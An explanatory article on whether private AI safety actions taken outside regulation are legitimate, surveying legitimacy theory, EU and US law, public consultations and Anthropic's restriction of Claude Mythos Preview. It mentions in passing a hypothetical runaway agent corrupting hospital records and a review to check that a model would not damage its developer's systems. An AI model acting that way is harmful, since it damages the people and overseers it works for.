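# Legitimacy and mandate for AI safety actions taken outside regulatory channels

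## What is a safety action outside regulatory channels, and what would a mandate for it be?

A safety action outside regulatory channels is a safety measure that no statute, rule or regulator's order requires and that no regulator has approved in advance. Companies that build advanced AI systems and the researchers who test them take many such measures. A company may decide not to sell a model it has trained, refuse a customer whose plans look dangerous, or propose to its competitors that they all slow down. Outside researchers examine models they did not build and publish what they find. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and most such actions are lawful.

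Many safety actions outside regulatory channels rest on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the law did not require companies to make. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls such commitments the governance mechanism actually in operation for the most capable AI systems. If that is even roughly right, private firms are making decisions of public importance, and it is fair to ask who gave them the authority to do so.

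A mandate is an identifiable grant of permission or power to act for a stated purpose, made by a body entitled to give it. A minister who praises a company's caution has not given it a mandate, because praise grants neither permission nor power. A bank can authorise a test of its computers by contract, but a chamber of commerce cannot, because the computers belong to the bank. If the contract is to test the bank's chatbot for leaks of customer data, the tester has no permission to read the directors' email, which is outside that purpose. The legal act that confers a mandate is an authorisation, and it may be a statute, an order, a licence, a contract or a court order. Ratification is approval given after an act by a body that could have authorised it beforehand.

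### Lawful, authorised, funded, accepted

Disputes about unrequested safety measures tend to conflate four questions: whether the act is lawful, whether anyone authorised it, whether anyone paid for it, and whether people accept it as rightful. Four invented cases show how these questions differ.

A start-up trains a model, dislikes what it finds in testing and deletes it. The deletion is lawful because the start-up owns the model. No one authorised the deletion or covers the loss, and the customers waiting for the model think the decision was arrogant.

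A legislature sets up a testing board with statutory power to inspect models but gives it no budget, and the public believes the industry controls it. On the first inspection, the board's staff break data protection law by copying thousands of private conversations. The board has authority to inspect despite these three problems.

A wealthy donor pays a team to break into a laboratory and erase a model that the donor considers dangerous. The team is well funded, but it is committing a crime, no one has given it the authority to act, and the public is appalled.

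Suppose an off-duty engineer notices that a stranger's AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) is corrupting a hospital's records. She guesses the stranger's password and shuts the agent down. The newspapers praise her, but she had no authority to do this, was not paid for it, and may well have broken computer access law.

The engineer's case also shows why it matters which sense of "legitimacy" is meant. Power is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people affected believe it is rightly held, and in the normative sense if it actually is. A survey can measure that belief but can't settle whether it is correct. Rost's version of the normative sense asks whether the people bound by a decision could assess and accept the reasons for it. Praise in the newspapers is evidence only of sociological legitimacy.

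Much confusion comes from answering one of the four questions with evidence about another. If critics accuse a developer of deciding on everyone's behalf who gets a technology, replying that it broke no law does little to answer them. Similarly, the testing board needs more than its statute to test a model.

### Five kinds of action, and how far each one reaches

Two sorts of company take most of these actions. A developer trains and supplies a model; a deployer puts a model to use in its own service or organisation. Together with outside researchers they do five different kinds of thing:

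- Restraining one's own model. A developer delays, limits or cancels a release, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Restricting customers. A developer or deployer turns a buyer away, forbids certain uses in its terms of service, or closes an account.
- Agreeing with rivals. The leading example is a pacing agreement, in which rival developers agree to slow or pause the development of more capable models.
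- Acting on systems that belong to others. A researcher probes a company's servers for flaws without asking, or a firm disables a runaway agent on somebody else's machine.
- Performing a public function, such as testing. An embedded evaluator, for instance, is an outside tester with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. An independent verification organisation is a private body, which government licenses or recognises, that certifies whether a developer meets a safety standard.

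The need for a mandate tends to grow as an action reaches further beyond the actor's own property and contracts, because the people it affects are less likely to have consented. A developer that shelves its own model needs no permission, since liberal legal systems ordinarily let owners do what the law does not forbid. A customer who signs a contract has agreed to its limits, so the contract provides the authority to enforce them. In a pacing agreement, the rivals have all consented, but their customers, who may get fewer or later products, have not, and competition law exists largely to protect people in that position. Someone who breaks into another person's computer acts without the owner's consent. A body that certifies models for a whole market may bind developers who never chose it and reassure members of the public who have never heard of it.

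Political theory addresses the same worry through the idea of non-domination, which Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Non-domination means that no agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. Rost tests for it by asking whether the people affected can challenge, review and override the decision. A mandate helps because its stated purpose sets a limit on what the actor may do, and its identifiable giver is someone to complain to when the actor exceeds that limit.

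The pattern is only a tendency. Suppose one developer owns the only model that can find a certain class of flaw in hospital software. If it keeps the model to itself, it is acting within its own property, but the decision affects every hospital. In the other direction, anyone with an ordinary account can put questions to a public model and publish a score. This looks like a public function, but it normally needs no permission beyond the terms of the account. The tester needs a mandate once they want to see what the developer would rather not show, or want others to treat the score as binding. So reach is a rough guide to the two things that matter, whether the people affected have agreed and whether they can refuse.

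### The regulatory channels as they stood in December 2026

What lies outside the channels depends on what lies inside, and that changed a good deal in 2025 and 2026.

The European Union has gone furthest, with rules in its AI Act for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* puts the threshold for models that can generate language at 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used in training. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. According to RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, providers of these larger models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must assess and mitigate the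 risks.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement has started gently, with requests for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response.

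Rost's description of voluntary commitments as the operative mechanism therefore needs qualifying for models sold in Europe, but it still partly holds. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

The AI Act's duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An employer that already tests its hiring software to that standard is acting on its own initiative as far as the AI Act is concerned.

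In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations. The statute, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

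New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text closely follows California's law and covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The agreed amendments also create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315.

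The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The White House has tried to displace state laws, but the main federal attempts have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is still unsettled. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that one of its two sponsors was rewriting it and might proceed without the other.

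Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's statute requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Much of what developers do for safety is therefore hard to classify as inside or outside regulatory channels. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, though each still writes its own. A developer whose framework says it will withhold a model with certain capabilities is now legally required to do so, but withholding a model for reasons the framework doesn't mention is still voluntary.

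Under European law, too, an action can begin outside regulatory channels and end inside them without any change in what the company does. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, a provider facing questions about a systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission may then make them binding by decision.

### What a mandate can confer

People who call for a mandate may want permission, immunity, money, access to information, or power over others, and being granted one of these does not bring the others.

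Permission makes an otherwise wrongful act rightful, as when an owner's consent turns a break-in into a security test. If the actor was already free to act, permission adds only reassurance. For example, a developer usually doesn't need a regulator's permission to cancel its own model.

Immunity protects the actor from liability or prosecution. It often takes the form of a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions. SB 53 contains something close to one. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then declare that it will follow that standard. To the extent that it does, it counts as complying with California's reporting rules. But once the developer has made the declaration, a breach of the federal standard also violates the California statute.

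Funding and legal authority often come separately. The United States Congress commonly creates a programme in one law and funds it in another, so a public body can have full legal powers but no money. A private grant can pay a testing team's salaries without giving the team a right to test anything.

Access to information matters most to testers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for refusal. California's law is far weaker on this point. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but those provisions don't entitle assessors to access. The largest developers also send the Office of Emergency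 Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the statute exempts these summaries from public records requests, so independent researchers cannot read them.

The strongest power a mandate can give is power over others, which is also the hardest to justify without a mandate. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

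The US Congress might create a comparable power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a clause in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". No private company or testing group could claim similar power over a competitor merely because it had good intentions.

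A public body can also delegate part of its power and keep the rest. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, who can then examine a system whose developer might otherwise have refused them access. If they conclude that the model is dangerous, they cannot order its withdrawal themselves, but they report to the Commission, which decides.

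## What makes an actor legitimate when no law has authorised it?

The experts the European Commission appoints to examine a model act on the Commission's authority. A company that writes its own safety rules has no such authority to act on, and theorists disagree about what it would need to be legitimate.

We can test each theory on one example. A developer publishes a policy on dangerous capabilities, promising to hold back any model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards work. Its own staff chose the threshold, run the tests and interpret the results, and its board can amend the policy. California's law may be why the company has a policy, but the law lets the company set the threshold, so it doesn't explain why anyone should accept this particular policy.

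### Belief, acceptance and results

Max Weber, the German sociologist whose work underlies most later accounts, treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. People may accept power because tradition supports it, because they are devoted to an exceptional leader (charismatic authority), or because officials hold and use it under general rules (legal-rational authority). The company's policy looks legal-rational, since it covers every model and named officers carry it out. But some of the company's admirers may be trusting the founder instead, and that trust could end when the founder leaves. For Weber, either belief would be enough to make the company legitimate, however the company gained it.

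The political theorist David Beetham objected that this makes legitimacy a matter of successful public relations. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) sums up his alternative as rule-conformity, justifiability and consent. Those in power must follow established rules, be able to justify those rules by beliefs that the governed share, and have some sign that the governed agree. The company can probably justify its policy, because hardly anyone wants biological weapons to be easier to make. It also follows its own rules, though its board can rewrite them. Consent is harder to establish, because although customers agreed to the terms of service, most of the people a weapon might kill are not customers and have done nothing that counts as agreeing.

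In management research, Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms of organisational legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the organisation being so easy to understand, or so familiar, that people take it for granted. The policy may have pragmatic legitimacy with a bank that buys the company's model, because it lowers the bank's own risk, and moral legitimacy with a biosecurity researcher who thinks it right. As more developers publish such policies, the public may come to see them as something any serious developer has, which would give them cognitive legitimacy. That would be poor evidence that the policies are any good, since cognitive legitimacy consists largely in people not asking whether they are.

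*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, adds compliance with regulation to the criteria. It also distinguishes organisations that audiences accept without much thought from those that someone has examined and found proper. For instance, shoppers take a long-established food company for granted, while government inspectors keep checking it. The AI company's legitimacy is "debated" in the chapter's terms, because the company is neither taken for granted nor examined and found proper.

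They also draw on an older distinction between two kinds of challenge. Critics making a performance challenge say that an organisation is doing its job badly, while those making a value challenge dispute whether it should have the job at all. Someone who asks why a private board decides how much biological risk the public will bear is making a value challenge, which even good test results cannot answer.

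Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, drew a similar distinction in his 1999 book on the European Union, *Governing in Europe*. Decisions have input legitimacy if they reflect the preferences of the people they govern, and output legitimacy if they effectively promote those people's common welfare. The company's policy has almost no input legitimacy because the public took no part in it, but it may have a good deal of output legitimacy if the threshold is sensible and the tests work. However, Scharpf tied output legitimacy to arrangements that give decision-makers a reason to serve the public, such as elections and independent expertise. He did not think decision-makers could certify their own results, and a company that grades its own tests has few such arrangements.

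### Institutions that no electorate chose

Weber and Suchman dealt with legitimacy in the sociological sense. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) deals with the normative sense, which it defines as the right to rule. The paper concerns bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, whose rules affect people who never elected them. States created those bodies by treaty, but no state created the company, so applying the paper's standard to a company extends it.

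They define an institution as legitimate if it is morally justified in making rules and the people subject to those rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them. Such reasons hold whatever one thinks of the particular rule. For example, a club member may keep to a rule she finds silly because she agreed to follow the club's rules. This is a strong claim for a company to make, because it means that a biologist who thought the threshold far too strict would still have a reason to respect it, simply because the company had issued it.

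Three of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions concern conduct. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights, and the company easily meets this condition. It must also provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. The company's policy had few alternatives before there were laws on the subject, but now that Europe and California have rules, a critic can reasonably ask whether public enforcement would provide those benefits better. Finally, the institution needs integrity, which means its behaviour must not diverge egregiously from its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges and UN bodies were accused of neglecting the UN's own accountability procedures.

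Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The company does poorly on this criterion because a legislature that has not yet acted has not consented.

Their most distinctive condition is that a legitimate institution must give outsiders, who know far less about it than insiders do, the information they need to judge it. It must also let them dispute who it answers to and by what standard. Being accountable to somebody is not enough. The World Bank, they observe, has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its policies affect. The company's board is accountable to investors in much the same way. They compare an outsider who is refused information to the buyer of a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic look at it. The buyer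 may fairly assume the worst. Our company has one good reason for secrecy, because the details of a biological test could help an attacker. That justifies keeping the details unpublished, but not withholding them from an independent expert who will keep them confidential.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the three conduct conditions as matters of degree, so an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them more fully. Black (2007), in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes*, doubts that anyone should propose improvements before understanding how such claims work in practice. She studies regulation in which the state is one participant among several or takes no part. These regulators have several audiences, and what satisfies one may alienate another. If the company keeps its biological tests secret, security officials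 may approve while academics complain that they can't check the work. Black also describes accountability as running both ways, since regulators respond to the demands made on them and try to shape those demands. On her account, the company may be legitimate to some people and illegitimate to others, and it will be trying to get more people to see it as legitimate.

These issues also arise outside AI. *Private regulation of the public sector* describes private bodies that regulate public ones, including some that constrain governments considerably without a legal mandate.

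### One episode, several verdicts

Suppose a new model crosses the company's threshold a week before launch. The board raises the threshold, publishes its reasons and releases the model, and a year later no one has been harmed.

Customers got their product, so the company keeps its pragmatic legitimacy. People who judge by results will be inclined to approve too, although one harmless year is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. Beetham would ask whether the policy allowed the board to do this. If it did, the company followed its rules, but those rules permit almost anything. Buchanan and Keohane's integrity condition is harder to satisfy, because a threshold that moves whenever a model reaches it defeats its own purpose. However, they would look for a pattern, and this is a single episode. The company lacks input legitimacy in Scharpf's sense, because the public had no say in either the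 old threshold or the new one.

Rost reports that when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, in May 2025, outside observers thought the change weakened several commitments. No external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Since then, California's SB 53 has required a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the developer still doesn't need anyone's approval.

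Rost then rates the legitimacy of six arrangements for governing AI, or proposed as models for it, as strong, adequate, strained or failing. American regulation of medical AI devices and international nuclear inspection are both rated "adequate". The EU's AI Act, the UK's AI Security Institute and the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing are all "strained". Only the voluntary commitments of the leading laboratories are "failing", because the laboratories design the commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging themselves. Even the commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 came out of talks between officials and executives, with no public deliberation and no vote in Congress.

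The verdict is plausible, but the argument for it has a gap. Rost's stated test depends on the reasons given to the people bound, while most of the evidence concerns the lack of democratic authorisation. A developer that publishes a threshold and explains it has offered a justification, even if it's a bad one. The UK institute also began without a statute, by ministerial decision, and Rost rates it only "strained". Someone applying the stated test strictly could rate the laboratories the same. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgments and asks for independent raters to repeat them.

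Rost's stronger point is that every part of the arrangement is self-referential. Publishing more will not fix this, because the laboratory also decides what the published results mean.

### Why good performance is not authorisation

Abiri's main theme is the absence of outside authorship. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Abiri asks who had the right to set those objectives and whether the people living with the system accept that authority, questions that successful alignment does not settle. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis.

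His evidence comes from social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to publish, organise and find an audience, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the conditions of online speech, and the firms risked losing users and being regulated. This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the resistance. Many critics complained about misinformation, harassment and the handling of personal data, which are failures of performance on any broad view of what a platform is for. The history shows that a company can do well on the measures it prefers and still not satisfy the public, but not that a company which did well on everyone's measures would meet the same resistance.

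Abiri thinks law can help in two ways, which he calls thin and thick legality. Thin legality is the outward form of law, such as published, stable rules that officials apply consistently. Under thick legality, a political community also writes the rules, hears the reasons for them and can contest them.

Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which thin legality, meaning legality without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made respondents in China see government policies as more legitimate, even censorship of online speech. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and respected, had a larger effect. This finding should worry anyone who equates legitimacy with belief, because if legal form can make censorship more acceptable, it can do the same for a developer's policy that constrains nothing. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations display procedures that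 change little in practice.

He condenses his advice into three principles.

Integration means making important rules in institutions that a society already treats as entitled to make them. For public bodies, these are legislatures and agencies. For private companies whose actions affect the public, Abiri suggests industry codes supervised by a regulator, municipal bodies or recognised professional orders. Licensed private overseers could be another option. The company's threshold would then appear in a code that a regulator had reviewed, with scheduled dates for amendment and a procedure for outsiders to petition for changes and receive a reply.

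Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that the local public knows how to use. Abiri takes this idea from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, who found that countries differ in how they habitually test public claims and decide what to believe. The company could do much of this immediately by issuing a plain-language rulebook with stable categories and a dated log of changes, and by giving notice before any important revision.

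For contestation to be credible, people need an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial forum with access to the record, and a remedy that can correct both the decision and the rule behind it. The company must not be able to decide which complaints the forum may hear.

Contestation is the hardest principle to apply to dangerous capabilities. A vaccine researcher can appeal if the company refuses her access, but someone who fears that the company will release too much shares a risk with everyone else and has no decision to appeal. That person would need Abiri's procedure for petitioning to change the rule, and some assurance that the company could not ignore the petition.

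### When lawmakers are slow

The obvious reply to Abiri is that somebody has to act, because developers release new models every few months and a statute can take years. If the company's policy prevents an attack, the people it saves are unlikely to object that it was never put to a vote.

Buchanan and Keohane partly support this reply. They warn against withholding support from useful institutions until they are fully just, since progress towards justice needs institutions that work. They also allow that an institution that fails one or two of their conduct conditions might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be grim enough, and it is able and willing to correct its failings. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standard for places that have neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public.

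The absence of a law excuses private action only within limits. A slow legislature doesn't give a company the same excuse as having no legislature, and California and the European Union have both now legislated on the most capable models. If lawmakers have considered a rule and rejected it, a company can't act as though they never decided. It also can't justify itself by citing the absence of a law that it lobbied to prevent.

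Results are also unusually hard to observe here, because the policy succeeds when no attack happens, and there might have been no attack without it. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's tests and its account of them. If results are to substitute for legal authorisation, people independent of the company therefore need to check them.

Buchanan and Keohane point out that disputes about legitimacy concern both whether an institution may act and whether other people should treat it as having authority. The urgency of the risk is a good reason for the company to act on its own policy, but a much weaker reason for competitors, governments or the public to defer to that policy. A passer-by who starts directing traffic after an accident may be doing the right thing, but drivers follow her signals because the signals are sensible, and can stop following them when the police arrive.

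Buchanan and Keohane use the phrase "duty dumping" for the habit of assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Developers sometimes make the same inference about themselves and may not notice they are doing it. They conclude that because only they can set the rules, setting them is rightfully their job.

### Can consulting the public take the place of a law?

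If the problem is that the public had no say, a company could consult the public. Abiri says this contributes to legitimacy when the participants are credibly representative and the materials and proceedings are open to review. The institution that adopts the rules must also be obliged to consider the participants' recommendations, and then either adopt them or justify departing from them. Without these conditions, he says, the exercise will look like ceremony. AI companies have run several consultations, but an older experiment at Meta bound the company more than any of these did.

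Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the company wrote. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what principles members of the public would choose. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

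The organisers set the question, supplied some opening statements and removed contributions they considered irrelevant, duplicated, hateful or technically unworkable. They kept the statements that won agreement across different groups of voters and rewrote them as training instructions, which formed the public's constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic trained one small model on each. The two models performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

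This was serious research, but it had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company later credited it with one principle in the constitution of its Claude 3 models, on respect for disability rights, and nothing obliged Anthropic to adopt it. The method also left statements that divided participants out of the final constitution, including those on whether an AI should give priority to the needs of marginalised groups. Yet people most want to know who decided when an issue is divisive. Participants considered how a chatbot should talk to its users, but nobody asked them how dangerous a model would have to be before Anthropic withheld it.

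**OpenAI's democratic inputs and collective alignment.** In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI proposed sample questions, such as when an assistant should give medical or legal advice, and chose the winners. It said from the start that the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. Most of the money went into methods for consulting people, so the programme produced more tools and lessons than rules.

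OpenAI then set up a team to work on "collective alignment", and in August 2025 it reported on a survey more directly connected to policy. Just over 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative answers to prompts that involve conflicting values. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It found broad agreement, drafted changes where people disagreed with the document, and adopted some of them but not all.

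Of the two companies, OpenAI came closer to meeting Abiri's duty to respond, because it published the changes it made and explained some of its decisions not to make others. But OpenAI had selected the prompts, and it decided whether to adopt each proposed change. The survey was also about how a model should answer its users, and did not cover the thresholds at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

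Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in October 2020, reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook and Instagram. It invites public comments on its cases, but its members are appointed experts and it works much like a court. Users can appeal to it, Meta can refer cases, and the Board chooses which to hear. Meta initially funded it with $130 million held in a trust. Under the charter, Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on particular pieces of content unless doing so could break the law, but the Board's recommendations on general policy are advisory.

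The Oversight Board's best-known case shows both its strength and its limits. In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely and referred the decision to the Board, which received more than 9,000 public comments. The Board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook settled on two years. No outside body could have made Anthropic or OpenAI reconsider in this way after their consultations. But Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, and the Board could not compel it to. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the Board complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure, but the changes went ahead.

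Abiri thinks court-like procedures of this kind can help legitimate how Meta moderates content, but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech in the first place. Citing Evelyn Douek, a scholar of online speech, he adds that the Board made Meta more transparent, but that its dependence on the company limited its access to data and its influence on what happened next.

The Board is the strongest of these cases, but even it has no mandate from the public. Meta bound itself to the Board's decisions, so the Board's authority comes from Meta and extends as far as Meta agreed. The consultations at Anthropic and OpenAI lack a public mandate for a different reason. If the sample is good, a survey of a thousand people is useful evidence of what others think. But nobody appointed those people to grant powers on everyone else's behalf, and they cannot withdraw the grant if the company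 misuses it. Making the results binding would not solve this, because the company would still have chosen to be bound.

Consultation can do more when a body with legal authority requires it. Suppose a regulator ordered the company in our example to submit its biological threshold to a representative panel, share its evidence with the panel's experts and answer objections in public. The panel would still only advise, but the company could no longer decide on its own whether to consult, which questions to leave out, or whether to reply.

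## Does a developer or deployer need permission to hold back or restrict its own system?

A developer or deployer ordinarily needs no permission. A company that trains a model owns it and may decline to sell it, and nobody has a general right to buy it. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a private business may choose its own customers as long as it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. However, discrimination law forbids some reasons for turning a customer away, a contract may oblige a company to keep supplying, and competition law occasionally requires a dominant firm to deal with others.

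### The argument from ownership

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended strong property rights, offered a moral version of the argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought a medical researcher who synthesises a new treatment may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because the refusal leaves sick people no worse off than if he had invented nothing. But he thought the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because travellers could have drunk there if nobody had claimed it. A developer that trains a model and keeps it looks much more like the researcher than the waterhole owner.

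Requiring permission would also delay urgent restrictions. A developer that discovered a danger on a Friday evening would have to keep selling the model until an official replied. Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), because the developer can release the model later but can't get published weights back. So if any step needs prior approval, it is publishing the weights.

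The American legal philosopher Morris Cohen had already given the classic reply to such arguments in "Property and Sovereignty" (1927). He argued that the right to exclude others from a thing is also a power over anyone who needs it, and that if they need it badly enough, the owner governs them much as a state would. A model that finds security flaws fits this description well, because whoever gets it first can repair their systems first, and the developer decides who has to wait.

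Nozick's comparison also fits such a model less well than it fits a medicine. A hospital without access may be no worse off today than if nobody had built the model. But in June 2026 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. The hospital would then face attackers using tools that better-connected organisations had spent months preparing for. The companies building these models helped to create that danger, whereas Nozick's researcher did not help to cause the disease.

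None of this means that a developer should sell to everyone, since that would also arm attackers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* welcomes Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview but finds the situation alarming, because no regulator could have demanded that decision and another company with the same model might have chosen differently. It proposes giving public authorities the power to test models and pause their deployment. Developers would then lose the discretion to release a dangerous model but would remain largely free to withhold one.

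### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

During training, Anthropic's staff saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company for the first time delayed wide internal use of a model for a 24-hour review, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

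Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make the model generally available. By then, it claimed to have found thousands of these flaws (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The decision to restrict the model was Anthropic's alone, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Under that policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and restricted the model largely because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

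Anthropic also chose who would get the model. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

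This was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, because a repaired browser protects everyone who uses it. It did less for a small hospital running its own old software. Anthropic also had business interests in the choice, since three launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to its models through their cloud services. That is a reason to want someone else to check the choice, though it doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly.

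When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it explained its criteria more fully. It said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access. Giving these reasons is better than publishing only a list of names, because outsiders can dispute them. However, the announcement included no way for organisations that Anthropic had left out to appeal.

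Anthropic informed government officials about the model and used their expertise, but it did not need their consent. Nolan, citing Axios, wrote on launch day that Anthropic had already privately warned senior American officials that the model made large cyberattacks more likely that year. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes briefings to the US and UK governments alongside the announcement. Government organisations were also among the outside groups that tested the model.

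The White House soon wanted more influence than that, and at the end of April it objected to Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many customers without slowing down the government's own use, including at the National Security Agency. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

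The White House had objected but had not issued a legal order. In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one officials had opposed. The dispute complicates the idea that public officials would distribute access more impartially than a company, because the government had a public duty to prevent misuse but was also a customer competing for a scarce service.

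**Defenders and critics.** In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the software developer Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) praised Anthropic for withholding the model, publishing its tests, briefing the government and helping other firms repair their software. These are good reasons to approve of what Anthropic did, but they don't address Just Security's complaint, which is about depending on the company to do it.

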